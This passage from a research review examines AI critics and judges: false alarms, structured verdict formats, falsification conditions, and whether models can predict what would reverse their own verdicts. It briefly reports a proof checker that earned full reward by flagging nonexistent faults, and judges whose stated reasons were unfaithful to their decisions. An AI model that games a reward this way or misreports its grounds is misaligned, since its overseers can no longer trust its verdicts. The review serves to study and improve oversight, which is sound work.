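A critic can also reject a faulty proof while blaming a step that is fine. If researchers score only the verdict, this false alarm counts as a success. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes an AI system that writes and checks proofs, found that the checker could earn full reward this way and trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets for measuring the two abilities separately. They contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. A model first classified the solution as flawed or not and then identified the error, and another model checked whether that error matched the one the expert had marked.

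| Material | Flawed or not? (best F1) | Named the expert's error (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Faulty arguments with the right conclusion | not scored | 40% |

The two columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Some apparent failures may be differences in wording or disagreements about where an error begins. Even when given both the correct and the flawed science solutions, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the expert about the first error only 79% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

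The last row matters most for auditing. It covers arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program worked but for a bad reason, and the task was to find what was wrong with the reason. The best model succeeded in 40% of cases and human experts in 26%. An auditor who knows that a critic's verdict is right will often miss that its stated fault is imaginary. Requiring a falsification condition would give the auditor one more thing to check, but the check would be misdirected if the condition were attached to the wrong fault.

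### When the helper is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested whether people can catch an AI system's errors when they know it is usually correct. In the study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer.

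These questions resemble falsification conditions in that each suggests where to look for a mistake, but none had to state what finding would reverse the answer. They did not improve accuracy overall, as people who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). In the first of two waves of participants, those with the questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

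After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. One said they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". But a layperson's search might expose a wrong answer only a fifth of the time (an invented figure). If so, and if the answer was 75% likely to be right before the search, finding nothing against it justifies raising confidence only to 79%.

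Poor questions were part of the problem. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was still only 55% for the questions it had marked as high priority. A model that can't identify why its answer is wrong may be equally bad at naming the evidence that would reveal the error.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69% of the time (p = 0.003). People shown arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The researchers also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both unaided people and the assistant alone. On its factual questions, people were right more often when they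 exchanged fewer messages with the assistant. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest, which works only as long as people know things that the model does not.

These were simple aids for non-experts, so the results are weak evidence about expert auditors or better critics. But they show that telling someone where to look is not enough if that person expects to find nothing there.

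### Keeping only the critiques that work

Another approach is to let a weak critic make mistakes and discard its bad critiques afterwards. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised.

Without a critic, the larger model answered 83.8% of graduate-level science questions correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. With a critic, that rose to 90.4%. The researchers also reused single critiques across attempts. Reusing a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one raised the figure to 92.4%, while reusing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one lowered it to 83.3%, slightly below the rate without a critic.

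This measure probably understates the harm from false alarms. A question counts as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, so critiques could make 15 right answers wrong without lowering the score. With one attempt, the critic raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a standard for relevance and usefulness. They then used distillation, training the larger model to answer as it would have with the critique. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on instruction following and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions. These were the best results during training, and accuracy on science questions had fallen to 39.3% by the end of that run. They did not train a comparison model on unfiltered critiques, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

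The filter checks that the revised answer is right, but not that the original was wrong. If a critic reports a nonexistent fault in a correct answer and the larger model ignores it, the revised answer is still correct, and only the relevance check can remove the critique. The correctness check also needs a known right answer, which an auditor of new work does not have.

*CAPE* (2025) reports that using a second model to check whether each reported issue exists cut the rate of invented issues from 19% to 4%. This filter does not need the critic to state a falsification condition. The figure does not show how many real issues the second model also threw out.

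### Could a falsification condition act as the filter?

To match the invented example at the start of this section, a stricter format would have to remove three-quarters of the false alarms but only one in eight of the correct objections. No study seems to have measured how falsification conditions affect either number. Several have measured the effects of other requirements, and their results are not close to that target.

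Asking a critic for more explanation can make it reject more correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen found that richer prompts cut the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted on one benchmark from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer reviewers on carefully checked benchmarks and found a much smaller effect. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate from 3.7% to 5.9% on the corrected labels, but 93% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests.

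Asking a critic for a fix may encourage false alarms because the request implies that something is broken. Requiring a falsification condition might have the opposite effect, because the critic has to consider how it could be mistaken, but that is a guess.

The peer-review benchmark shows that a required format can filter out the wrong complaints. On machine-learning papers, a structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's complaints from 131 to 69, and the clearly false ones from 12 to 9. It removed a quarter of the false complaints and half of the others. Most of the lost complaints were general ones, which the panel seldom judged false. That may be partly because vague complaints are hard to prove wrong, which was Popper's objection to Adler. Judging critics by their false-alarm rate can reward them for making few claims that anyone could check.

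Effects also vary by model. *MARQ* (2026), a structured system for reviewing engineering requirements, reduced false alarms about whether a requirement was necessary from 73% to 26% on average with the small model Gemma 3, but raised them from 28% to 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest evidence for the format is still the 14% fall in false alarms that Kumar and colleagues saw when a judge had to cite a numbered sentence.

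A falsification condition could reduce false alarms in two ways. The critic might drop a complaint if it cannot produce a condition that would refute it, or if it finds the refuting evidence already in the work. Alternatively, software or a person could look for that evidence and discard the complaint if they find it. The second way is more dependable because it does not rely on the critic to assess its own complaints accurately or report them truthfully.

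*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a proof-checking prompt that admits a complaint only if it quotes the exact text, explains why the step fails and shows how the failure damages the conclusion. A reviewer who suspects a gap must name what remains unproved and can't merely write "not shown". Such a strict rule should discourage lazy complaints, but it would also suppress some true suspicions, because a reviewer can correctly sense a problem before being able to locate it.

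The Opus critic in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle transcript dropped a correct suspicion because it could not give the right answer. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed even when they could not write a useful critique of it, and found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

A developer could keep these suspicions in a field separate from the verdict, where the critic records a doubt and an estimate of how likely a fault is, without rejecting the work. Auditors could follow up the most likely ones when they have time.

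## Does asking for a structured verdict make an AI judge more accurate?

A developer who adds an evidence or falsification field to a judge's output may hope that filling it in improves the verdicts. Several experiments have changed what a judge must write while keeping the judged work the same. Most tested lists of evidence or criteria. The few that tested something like falsification mainly studied models that write code or investigate a puzzle, which are different tasks from judging.

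### Exact evidence from both answers

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, compare 1,500 pairs of answers under four sets of instructions:

- In standard judging, the judge compares the answers, explains its reasoning, names the criterion that decided the matter, and picks A, B or a tie.
- In structured judging, it must also list its criteria and exact evidence from both answers.
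- In an "evidence lock", one call to the model lists strengths, errors and evidence without picking a winner. A second call sees only that list and gives the verdict.
- In a "pointwise lock", two calls assess one answer each, and a third compares the two written assessments.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which makes 24,000 verdicts in all.

| Instructions | Agreement with human preference (Claude / GPT-5) | Verdict changed when the answers swapped places (Claude / GPT-5) | Average output (Claude, in tokens) |
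|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% / 75.8% | 11% / 8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 76.0% / 75.6% | 9% / 8% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% / 70.0% | 19% / 16% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% / 69.2% | 19% / 13% | 6,825 |

Asking for criteria and exact evidence had almost no effect on accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from standard judging runs from −0.3 to +1.7 points for Claude and from −1.1 to +0.7 for GPT-5, so a gain of more than two points is unlikely on this material.

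Singh's comparison measured only what exact evidence adds for a judge that already reasons and explains its verdict. Standard judging already required an explanation and a deciding criterion, and both models reasoned privately before writing anything. A judge that otherwise outputs only a single letter might gain more.

The experiment also counted a verdict as correct if it chose the answer people had preferred or rated higher, whether or not that answer was factually accurate. If listing the evidence had led a judge to notice a false statement that the human raters missed, its agreement with them would have gone down. So the experiment can't rule out that structured judging makes judges better at factual questions.

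The explanations did not improve either. A separate model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons the human raters had given. Claude mentioned the raters' deciding criterion in 72.1% of cases with structured judging and 73.4% with standard judging. It reached the preferred answer for a wrong reason slightly more often with structured judging (3.8% against 2.6%). No person checked the separate model's labels.

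### Judging from the record alone

The evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5 compared with structured judging, and it roughly doubled the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. With the lock, agreement was also lower than under standard judging for both judges on all three datasets.

The likely reason is that the second call, which gave the verdict, could not see the two answers or even the user's question. Suppose a parent asks for a safe dose for a small child. Answer A gives the adult dose and cites a source, and answer B gives the right dose without one. If the list shows only that A cites a source and B does not, the second call will probably choose A. A judge that sees the question and both answers can still notice that A's dose is wrong.

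As Singh acknowledges, the lock changed several things at once. It added a call, froze the list and removed the source, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each change mattered. The instructions for the first call also ruled out saying which answer was better, so its list may have recorded strengths without showing how much they should count. A thin list may also simply produce more ties, and each tie counted as a disagreement because the human labels always name a winner.

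Kumar and colleagues selected verbatim sentences from the source for each claim, and their judge found errors nearly as well with this 11% of the source as with all of it. A judge's own notes seem to be a poorer substitute for the source. In another test, the judge did worse when asked to restate the background before judging. When it also lacked the source, the share of errors it found fell from 83% to 65%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it was checking the answer against its own restatement.

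A structured critique can therefore accompany the work it judges, but whoever decides next should still receive the work itself. This matters when developers pass verdicts from one model to another, because each model may receive only the previous model's summary.

### Listing both sides, then choosing one

Letting judges see the source does not solve the problem either. Some judges in *Cherry-pick Override* took a side despite having listed opposing evidence, even though they could see both their list and the original evidence. The table compares their verdicts with the ones they gave without making a list.

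| Judge | Took a side on claims labelled "conflicting" (without / with the list) | Said "conflicting" about one-sided evidence (without / with) | Had listed opposing evidence before taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% / 18% | 9% / 20% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% / 22% | 5% / 8% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 39% | 4% / 4% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% / 25% | 18% / 13% | 13 of 37 |

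Three judges gave one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims less often after listing the evidence, and the change is statistically significant for each. But while GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer of these verdicts, it also gave 11 more false verdicts of "conflicting", which offset most of its improvement. It mainly used that label more often. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a visible increase in false "conflicting" verdicts.

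A further test asked whether the judges had overlooked the conflicting evidence or had seen it and taken a side anyway. Each judge received the claim and the evidence again in a fresh context that didn't mention verdicts. It had to say whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial contradiction, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 claims where it had taken a side despite conflicting evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Where they had rightly taken a side, they found both for only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively.

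These two judges could evidently find and quote the evidence against their verdicts when asked directly. That doesn't prove they had noticed it when they gave the verdict, since the question itself directed them to it. The test gave no usable result for the other two judges, which found a conflict in only 56% and 54% of the claims they had themselves called conflicting. The study had set the minimum at 70% in advance.

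An attempt to check the labels behind all these rates failed, and the full check never took place. In a trial run, two reviewers labelled 20 claims. One marked three as conflicting, and the other marked two different ones. They agreed that the remaining 15 (75%) were not conflicting, but two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on about 78%.

Explaining the verdicts had a much larger effect than listing the evidence. The main prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. When the prompt gave only a short definition of each label, GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 63% of the conflicting claims instead of 29%, a difference of 51 claims. The paper contradicts itself about which wording produced fewer false "conflicting" labels. Even on the less favourable reading, the detailed wording added nine false labels for GPT-5.6 Terra, a far better trade-off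 than the 17 for 11 it got from listing evidence. A developer whose judge picks sides too readily should rewrite the definition of the verdict before adding fields to the output.

### Longer thinking or a better form?

A judge that fills in more fields also writes more, and models often do better when they write out their working before answering. *Cherry-pick Override* turned off or minimised its judges' reasoning, so some of the lists' benefit may have come from the extra writing.

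*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) directly compared small judges from the Qwen 3 family using either "thinking mode" (written reasoning before the answer) or some other aid instead. The judges chose between two responses, one of which was known to be better. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter judge, with averages calculated from the four published categories.

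| Help given to the judge | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1× |
| A written rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| A good reference answer | 85.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
| Thinking mode | 89.7% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

Thinking helped about twice as much as the rubric overall, and nearly all of the difference came from reasoning problems and difficult chats. The rubric helped more than thinking on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't infer. Jayarao and colleagues say this advantage holds across model sizes, but their smallest judge did worse on safety with the rubric (44.0%) than without it (47.8%). The main comparison used rubrics only with thinking turned off, so it doesn't show whether a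 rubric helps when thinking is on.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also found that written reasoning helped judges most in domains that require a lot of reasoning. For other kinds of work, the format of the verdict can matter more than reasoning. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that call software tools. Turning thinking on or off changed one judge's score by at most 0.2 points. For another judge, a form with a separate entry for each quality being judged beat free-form text by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and a different set of agent outputs, the form's advantage was only 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, and free-form text was 0.8 points better on hard tasks. Showing the judge the correct answer could matter more than either thinking or the form, raising the score from 76.6 to 84.1 on hard tasks attempted by one small model.

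These results fit together if a form helps mainly by reminding the judge to check each item, while thinking helps it solve problems. Stating a falsification condition involves some of both, because the judge has to consider one more possibility and often has to reason about the subject to find a good condition. A judge that already thinks at length may do this anyway, which would explain why Singh's two reasoning models gained nothing from longer output.

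The order of the fields could matter too, since a reason written after the verdict can't change it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had the same judge assess 299 conversations with two prompts. One asked for a verdict in a marked field, and the other required evidence and a rationale before the verdict. The two verdicts matched in 275 cases, or 92%. There were no correct answers to compare them with, but since only 8% of verdicts changed, the second prompt could have raised accuracy by at most eight points, and only if every change was from wrong to right.

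Some of that 8% may be noise. In *Cherry-pick Override*, an open model's verdicts changed on 62 of 279 claims when a different provider ran it with the same prompt. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' step-by-step records, reports a check in which changing only the required output fields changed no decisions.

### Criteria written in advance

A judge that invents its criteria while reading can choose ones that suit the answer it already prefers. To address this, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested having the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every comparison of answers to that question.

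The study measured two kinds of inconsistency. A judge is locally inconsistent if its preference changes when the two answers swap places. It is globally inconsistent if its preferences do not form a ranking, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On a hard set, where one model had written all six answers to each question, local inconsistency ranged from 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. Human raters disagreed on 33% of pairs, but a different person judged each order. Writing the rubric in advance reduced local inconsistency by 16.1% and global inconsistency by 11.0%.

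More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is almost perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues give two reasons to expect a connection. First, inconsistency implies errors. For example, if at least five verdicts have to change before the preferences form a ranking, at least five are wrong. Second, across 13 judges, those with more inconsistencies also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation about 0.89). But the first reason only gives a minimum number of errors, and the second compares different models and doesn't test whether a rubric makes any one model more accurate.

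Accuracy figures from Jayarao and colleagues suggest that a rubric can make an AI judge more accurate, but the researchers had prepared a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark. Those rubrics gave the judge information about what counts as a good answer. A rubric that the judge writes itself can help it apply one standard consistently, but adds no new information.

The same applies to a falsification condition, since the judge writes it. To borrow the useful part of the rubric experiment, a developer could have the judge write down, before it reads the work, what evidence would and would not count as support.

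### Tests of falsification itself

There is little evidence that falsifiers improve judgment in the system that comes closest to the full format. Tomihari and Ichikawa did not test the falsifiers separately, but their results on 1,055 programming problems show how much of the system's advantage came from writing new answers. They break down the results of both the system and the ranking-only method by how many of the five initial programs were correct.

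With Gemma 4 31B, the full system solved 938 problems and the ranking method solved 924. The full system's lead came entirely from writing new programs, which gained it 18 problems where all five initial programs were wrong. On problems where the initial programs were a mix of right and wrong, it solved four fewer than the ranking method. With Qwen3-32B, the full system gained seven problems from new programs and four on the mixed problems, and lost one where every initial program was right. The mixed problems are the ones that test judgment, because they require choosing between right and wrong programs, and on these the full system's gain with Qwen and loss with Gemma cancel out.

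Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tested falsification in a simulated world with hidden laws. An AI agent learns a theory that works at first and then fails, and has 200 actions to find out why. The researchers counted how many of 18 possible findings the agent made, including a finding only if the agent had produced the evidence and written down the right inference.

Five models played with and without extra procedures. Under self-critique, the agent periodically summarised its best explanation, its unanswered questions and the beliefs that the evidence had contradicted. Under falsification, it kept several rival explanations, each with predicted outcomes, and judged possible next tests by which explanations they could refute. The falsification procedure comes close to attaching a falsification condition to each hypothesis.

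Self-critique added 0.23 findings on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.55) and falsification added 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.56). Neither gain is statistically significant, and falsification required about 20 times as many extra model calls as self-critique. With falsification, the number of episodes in which the agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. The agents ran more experiments but drew hardly any more correct conclusions from them, like the intelligence analysts who became better at rating evidence but no more accurate.

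Agents in this world had to invent a new explanation, which is harder than checking one sentence against a source. A critic that only has to look for a mortality table might benefit more from being told to look for one.

### Content or mere presence?

If adding a falsification field improves a judge, the improvement might come from the idea of falsification or simply from having another heading to fill in. Mehmet İşcan has tried to separate these two explanations in a series of placebo experiments on code-writing models, most of them very small.

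*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested an instruction to treat each program as a conjecture and attack it with severe tests. One comparison prompt kept only the instruction's headings, and another matched its length but gave ordinary programming advice. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had eight attempts at each of 164 problems. It solved 34.8% of them at least once with no extra instruction, 56.7% with either the full falsification instruction or the headings alone, and about 54% with the ordinary advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95% to 97% under every condition, which left almost no room for improvement.

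In a small test of judging in the same study, the 0.5-billion-parameter model used the falsification criteria to choose the best of its own eight attempts. It chose correctly 25.6% of the time, about the same as random selection. Such a small model may be unable to judge programs under any instructions. A more capable AI judge in the study, which scored answers for their scientific method, gave 10 points out of 20 to an answer that contained only the right headings.

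*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether criticism helps because of its content. Small models had four new attempts at each of 40 problems that they had repeatedly failed. They passed the visible tests on 10 problems with prompts based on real patterns in earlier errors, and on 12 with placebo prompts that kept the form but removed the relevant content. Further training on the content made no clear difference either. The model passed on 8 problems after training on real errors, 8 without the training, and 10 after training on errors matched to the wrong tasks. These differences are far too small to show that the placebo was better, and the study did not run the hidden tests that would have confirmed the successes.

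Criticism of the specific program did better. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), small models retried 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The researcher showed them different material and counted the cases they then solved, this time including hidden tests:

- With their own failed program alone, they solved 8.
- With the failed program and generic advice in bullet points, they solved 11.
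- With the failed program and the results of running it on a test, they solved 26.
- With nothing from the earlier attempts, they also solved 26.

Real test results worked better than generic bullets in the same layout (p = 0.004), so the content of the criticism mattered here. But the models did just as well when they started over from scratch. Seeing the failed program apparently led them to repeat its mistakes, and the test results only made up for that. The advantage over generic bullets also reversed in a small separate sample, so the comparison needs repeating.

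The result of running a program is direct evidence about that program, while the real error patterns in *Form, Not Content?* came from earlier failures and may not apply to it. If the same distinction holds for judges, a falsification condition will improve accuracy mainly when somebody carries out the check it names and reports the result. Stating the condition without doing the check may improve accuracy no more than an empty heading would.

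### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment seems to add or remove a "what would change this verdict" field while keeping the rest of the judge's prompt the same. It would not be difficult to run one in which judges assess work with known errors, with the source always in view and the same thinking budget for every group. One group would give only a verdict and an evidence pointer, a second would add a falsification condition, and a third would instead add a field of the same length unrelated to falsification, such as a summary of the work. The researchers could also vary whether the falsification condition came before or after the verdict.

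The experiment would have to be fairly large. When the same items go through two formats, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

items = 7.85 × share of verdicts that change ÷ (net gain in accuracy)²

If the new field changes 8% of verdicts, as reordering the fields did, with 5% of all verdicts going from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two points. Detecting that gain takes about 1,600 items (7.85 × 0.08 ÷ 0.02²), and detecting a one-point gain would take about 6,300. Many comparisons in this area use a few hundred items or fewer, too few to detect effects of this size.

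Singh's judges gained little from listing evidence, so requiring a falsification condition will probably raise accuracy by a point or two at most for judges that already reason before answering. Acting on the condition is a separate intervention. In *ProofPatch*, adding computer-checked evidence to the judge's prompt did not improve its accuracy. When the researchers used the strictest of that evidence to overrule the judge, only seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts changed, but five of those changes were corrections.

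## Do AI judges know what would reverse their verdicts?

A re-run test checks whether a falsification condition correctly predicts what the judge will do. Few researchers seem to have run such tests on AI judges that assess other models' work. Most have tested models on their own predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, or on their explanations of decisions made under someone else's rules. In those tests, the models often named changes that did not reverse the decision, especially when the change had to be small or the decision had several independent grounds.

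### The re-run test, step by step

For the verdict "unsupported" on the medical trial, where the condition was a mortality comparison with a control group, the test goes as follows:

1. Ask the judge about the unchanged material several times, each time in a fresh context, and record how often it answers "unsupported".
2. Make the change that the condition names and nothing else. Here, that means adding a table to the source that shows about a fifth fewer deaths in the treated group than in the control group.
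3. Ask for the verdict again, as many times as before and with the same instructions. The new contexts must not contain the first verdict or the condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an edit that should make no difference, such as putting the source's paragraphs in another order.

The fresh context matters because models readily change their answers within a conversation. In one test, Tapwal and colleagues had five small models compare two summaries with swapped labels, then told the models the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. A judge that changes its verdict this readily would pass almost any re-run test held in the original conversation.

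Asking several times matters because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled it: Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Four of the original 30 responses were free of the mistake, so a single re-run with no edit would have "reversed" Gemma's answer about 13% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted the rate by at most 15, and they dropped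 the cases in between.

### Validity and minimality

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured two properties of the changes that models generate to reverse their own answers. A change is valid if making it reverses the model's answer in a fresh context. It is minimal if no smaller change would reverse the answer.

A condition can easily have one property without the other. "Ten large trials, each showing 20% fewer deaths" would almost certainly reverse the verdict on the medical trial, but an auditor who has found one such trial still wouldn't know whether one is enough. "One more sentence about patient outcomes" is a small change, but it probably wouldn't reverse the verdict.

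Minimality is hard to measure on text because nobody can list every possible version of a document. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three tasks with only two to four features each. In the house-price task, a model was given a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicted whether the price was above $1.5 million. The researchers collected the model's answer for each of the 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly where its answers switched.

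They measured the distance *d* between two houses by taking the difference in each feature as a share of that feature's full range, and averaging over the features. The excess distance of a valid change is then

excess distance = *d*(original, model's version) − *d*(original, nearest version that reverses the answer)

Suppose a model puts a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor below $1.5 million. The nearest house it would put above that price has 4,000 square feet and is otherwise identical. Floor area in the task runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance between the two houses is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.05. If the model names the largest house in the task (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), the distance is about 0.75. That change is valid, but its excess distance is 0.70. If the model names a house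 that differs only in having 2,500 square feet, the change is smaller but invalid, because the model would still put that house below $1.5 million.

### Large changes worked, and small ones mostly failed

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. After each answer, they asked the model to revise the details so that it would have given the other answer. In one version any revision would do, and in the other the model had to make the smallest one that worked. The table shows the published results averaged across the seven models.

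| Task | Valid (any change / smallest change) | Excess distance of valid changes (any / smallest) | Found the exact minimum (any / smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% / 36% | 0.13 / 0.02 | 9% / 18% |
| House prices | 96% / 20% | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0% / 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% / 27% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0% / 14% |

When the models could name any change that would reverse their answer, they nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 named the largest house in the task 46% of the time. A critic could also choose such safe conditions deliberately.

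When the models had to name the smallest change that would reverse the answer, most of the changes they named were too small to do so. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task. The newer and more capable models had no clear advantage.

Unstable answers explain few of the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of the changes that had failed with Llama 3.3 70B failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the stronger models' failures either. Given four houses, o3 picked the one nearest to a fifth house in all of 1,000 trials, and two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time. The other four models did so only 58% to 72% of the time.

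The most likely reason is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never addressed whether its revised house would change its own answer, and it often wrote as if another model would decide. But telling it to imagine itself answering afresh raised its share of valid changes only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%.

These models are old, and predicting a price from four numbers is very different from judging a report. Real verdicts also have no grid of possible inputs, so nobody can compute an excess distance for "unsupported". As a rough substitute, an auditor could make only part of the change, such as adding the mortality figures without a control group, and re-run the judge. If the verdict still reverses, the judge accepts weaker evidence than its stated condition required, which matters to anyone relying on its other verdicts.

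### Do newer or larger models do better?

Larger models are better at identifying what would reverse their verdicts, at least among older open models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the classification.

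In their comparison of prompts, one prompt had the model first identify the evidence behind its answer and then change that evidence. The edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A critic that has to give its evidence pointer before its falsification condition may likewise write a condition that looks more sensible but predicts its behaviour less well. Keeping the first answer in view while the model wrote its edit worked best in 12 of 20 settings, so it seems sensible to have the critic write the condition in the original conversation and to test it in a fresh one.

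*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports the closest thing to a re-run test on a realistic decision. AI systems read a patient's record and a clinical trial's entry criteria, decided whether the patient was eligible, and gave reasons. The researchers then changed the case so that the conditions a system had named as decisive no longer held, and had the same system decide again. Systems relying on a language model alone matched patients to trials reasonably accurately, but gave reasons that were not faithful to their decisions.

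The same paper describes a way to avoid the guesswork. A language model translates the patient's record and the trial's criteria into logical formulas, and a separate program called a solver makes the decision. If the solver rejects a patient, it keeps the criteria fixed and searches for the fewest facts about the patient that would have to change to reverse the decision. Because the solver derives these changes from the formulas, they always reverse its decision. The guarantee covers only the formulas, so if the language model misreads the record, the stated conditions will be wrong about the real patient. The method also doesn't work for a verdict such as "this essay's argument is weak", which has no agreed criteria to translate.

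Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler kind of forecast, in which a model only had to say whether a given edit would change its answer. In one test, Qwen models judged whether people who had posted their stories on a Reddit forum had behaved badly. Each post came with the user's opinion, and the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then asked whether removing the opinion would change the answer. Re-runs had shown that it would in half of the cases. The table shows how often each forecaster said "yes".

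| Forecaster | Qwen3-8B (answer would change / would not) | Qwen3.5-397B (would change / would not) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| The model itself, after training on such forecasts | 82% / 9% | 11% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 67% / 12% | 32% / 3% |

Before training, each model gave the same reply in every case, so its forecasts were useless here. The larger model did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. It identified 19% of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer, compared with 62% for Opus. All the Qwen models answered without written reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

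Training improved the models' forecasts of their own behaviour, apparently without giving them any private insight into themselves. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour that Qwen3-8B was trained on, it forecast that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. The same was true with the roles reversed.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models may know a little about themselves that outsiders don't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. An observer could predict a model's behaviour slightly better from its own explanation, even when the other models were stronger. Measured as a share of the largest possible improvement in prediction, the advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. *Do LLM Self-Explanations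 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped a weak AI observer far more than a strong one, which could already predict most of the behaviour without them.

Developers therefore have little reason to rely on an AI judge alone to find out what its verdict depends on. A second model can suggest edits, and re-running the judge can show which ones change the verdict. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, a full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model.

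### When a verdict has several independent grounds

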